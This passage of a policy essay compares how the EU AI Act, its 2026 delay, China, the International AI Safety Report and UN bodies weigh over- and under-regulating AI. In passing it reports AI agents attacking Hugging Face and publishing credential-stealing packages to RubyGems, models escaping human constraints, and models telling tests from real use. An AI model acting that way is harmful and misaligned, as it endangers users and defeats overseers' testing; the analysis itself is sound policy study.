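Of these policymakers, Newsom came closest to treating a regulation as a cause of catastrophe when he warned about false security. He used the warning to argue for a better law, and a year later he signed one that still singles out models by the computing power used to train them.

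## How the European Union, China and international bodies have weighed them

The European Union already had a detailed AI law while American officials were improvising. In July 2026, the EU postponed a central part of that law six days before it was due to take effect.

### How the AI Act sorts risks

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Developers may sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a robot perform surgery, only if they manage the risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mostly concern disclosure. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated would be 85% of the total when it prepared the law.

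This approach doesn't suit general-purpose models, so legislators added separate rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 3* of the Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the European market, for example by harming public health or security. That definition covers a wave of fraud as well as human extinction. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more specific and names loss of control and biological weapons.

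Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs a tenth of that size, whereas the AI Act allows them and requires developers of the largest models to test for dangers and report serious incidents. The threshold could become too high or too low as computing power gets cheaper and methods improve. The Commission can respond by changing the number or by designating a smaller model individually.

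### Built-in means of correction

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also carry out wider reviews in 2028 and 2029, and review enforcement in 2031. It can itself change the high-risk list and the computing threshold through delegated acts. These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either institution can revoke this power at any time.

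The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses only within limits. To add one, it must show that the use is at least as dangerous as those already listed, and the use must fall into one of eight areas that legislators chose in advance. To remove one, it must show that the use is no longer high-risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. A new law is therefore still needed to correct two kinds of mistake: omitting a danger in an area nobody foresaw, and imposing extreme burdens for slight protection.

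The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. Officials sorted 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other European laws. Most participating member states saw no reason for changes yet, because the bans had only just begun to apply and the high-risk rules hadn't started. One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems meant to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws already covered the danger but promised to keep watching it.

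The review found one gap, AI that produces child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators closed it with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, eighteen months after the last incidents in the sample. That is fast for a legislature, and the harm was easy to recognise.

Every member state must also set up at least one sandbox for supervised trials, which the Commission expects to reveal gaps in the law. But legislators moved the deadline for opening them from August 2026 to August 2027, so this important source of evidence will arrive late too.

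### The postponement

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have started the high-risk rules once technical standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The table shows the main changes.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
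| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse images or intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The EU delayed the rules mainly because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and many countries had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

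The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million. Even the higher figure is about half a percent of the $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it said the changes were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for a sixteen-month delay. The savings estimate also leaves out any harm during the delay to job applicants or borrowers whom the rules would have protected.

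Critics attacked the revision from both sides. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser) describes reports that the Trump administration had pressed for looser rules. Groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that yielding to this pressure would expose Europeans to serious risks. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and gained Brussels only time. Both criticisms may be right, since Europeans will have less protection until the end of 2027 and companies will then face most of the same burdens.

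In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch objects to the Act's whole approach. He argues that both the Act and a ban on American state AI laws would undermine their own aims, and that a few narrow duties, such as good documentation, could make AI safer without hindering innovation much.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the revision binding law on 27 July 2026, eight months after the European Commission proposed it. This is good evidence that Europe can change a costly AI law quickly. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call it a fallacy that governments get only one chance to regulate AI, but they concede that rules tend to persist because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

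The case provides less evidence about whether governments learn from their mistakes. The high-risk rules had never applied to anyone, so nobody could have learned from experience whether they were too strict. Large technology companies in Europe and America had also lobbied for looser rules, according to TRT World, and the victims of a mistake may not have such powerful allies.

Part of the delay's effect could also be permanent. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt unless the developer later changes the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell the same version for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

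The revision did not relax the rules for the most capable models. Those rules stayed on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers over some systems built on such models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. Europe postponed rules that mostly concern ordinary harms, so the delay can't show how easily it would loosen a control meant to prevent a catastrophe.

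### A definition written for something else

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. But legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it when they added the rules for models. An incident counts only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

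The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* applies this definition to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under European law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

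The Commission had noticed the problem and worked around it with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. OpenAI reported the attack, although neither document binds courts or companies. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

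A second gap concerns models that a company never sells. The Act covers models on the European market, but the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one OpenAI did not intend to release. The duty to report probably applied only because the attack also involved agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. If the next attack involves only internal models, a developer could argue that it had no duty to report it.

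This is a clear case of misdirected control, because the law requires reports from the right companies but defines reportable incidents so badly that the most informative ones may go unreported. A missing report could deprive regulators of the warning they need to prevent a catastrophe, though it wouldn't cause one by itself.

The 2026 revision of the Act also left the error in place, although it changed other definitions in the same article. Legislators finished their work before the details of the attack on Hugging Face were known, but the Commission's guidelines had already shown that the wording was a problem. The Commission can't correct the definition on its own, because its delegated powers don't cover that article. Its draft guidance on high-risk systems also leaves out incidents involving models (European Commission, 2025).

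The Institute for Law & AI suggests clearer guidelines that cover attacks by models and some near misses. It also suggests that companies that report incidents might be protected from penalties, as in aviation. It finds a similar flaw in California's SB 53, which requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. It recommends letting a state agency add new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature, a remedy Europe could also use.

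### China

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* on the news site ifeng. If the life cycle includes training and internal testing, the standards could cover models that never go on sale, which are hard to cover under the European law.

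An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay commits China to nothing, but it weakens the claim that China's leadership ignores the danger, which people often use to argue that slowing AI development in the West would be pointless.

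Chinese officials also fear the opposite error. The State Council's 2017 AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition and called on the country to seize the initiative. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and urged officials to face the country's weaknesses and work harder. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold others back. In these texts the danger of too little AI is that China falls behind, partly because of foreign governments' controls, whereas Bostrom is concerned about people who die while the whole world waits.

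China has corrected an over-strict rule at least once. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have required generative AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, three months later, asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted models that companies don't offer to the public, which gave developers room to experiment but left internal models largely outside its scope. The government called the regulation "interim", and Chinese agencies can replace such rules quickly. But they may find it harder to learn that a rule is wrong, because journalists, courts and campaigners have much less freedom to say so.

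### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads and more than 100 experts help write, describes for governments the risks of both acting early and waiting. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

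The latest edition, from February 2026, describes the risk of acting early a little differently, as entrenching measures that don't work. That makes it important to be able to repeal a rule as well as to choose a good one. Waiting leaves society exposed to serious harm. The experts leave the choice of policy to governments.

They also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so waiting may produce less evidence than regulators hope. The European review also had limited evidence, because it relied mainly on incidents reported in the media and could not count those that companies kept private.

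The report presents a lopsided dilemma in which acting too late can end in disaster, while acting too early wastes effort or leaves bad rules in place. Neither edition's version of the dilemma includes people who might die because regulation delayed a cure, or a ban that is never lifted. Anyone who takes these losses seriously would need to add them before using the dilemma to compare policies.

### Summits and the United Nations

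Governments first discussed frontier AI together at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also asked countries to consider proportionate, pro-innovation regulation, but it didn't describe too much regulation as a catastrophe.

The emphasis of the international summits then shifted, and their names changed with it. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. This was a strong warning about over-control, but it concerned damage to an industry rather than a catastrophe. The United States and Britain declined to sign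 the summit's final statement.

In its interim report of December 2023, the UN's advisory body on AI used the term "missed uses" for the benefits people lose when they avoid AI out of excessive caution. One example was education in places where hundreds of millions of students lack good teaching materials. The idea is close to Thierer's point about unseen losses, and it draws attention to people in poor countries, who tend to be overlooked in debates between the United States, the EU and China. But a school that avoids AI now can still adopt it later, so a missed use of this kind is usually a reversible error.

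In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss its findings, but neither can impose rules. The next month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

### Which error each treats as graver

The table compares what these authorities stress in their laws and statements. The middle column is interpretive, since none of them formally ranks the two errors.

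| Authority | Error it treats as graver | How it can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Too little protection of health, safety and rights | Yearly reviews, delegated changes and new laws |
| China | Loss of control and falling behind, with no clear ranking | Interim rules that agencies can replace |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Acting too late | New editions as evidence changes |
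| AI summits | Catastrophic misuse or accidents in 2023, increasingly lost opportunities since | New declarations, which bind nobody |
| United Nations | Harm from AI, with missed uses and unequal access close behind | Scientific reports and regular talks |

The European Union has the most developed system for correcting its own rules, but the incident definition shows that a known mistake can remain after a revision if nobody with influence makes fixing it a priority. International declarations are much easier to revise because they require so little. For the same reason, governments and developers can easily ignore them, whether they are mistaken or sound.
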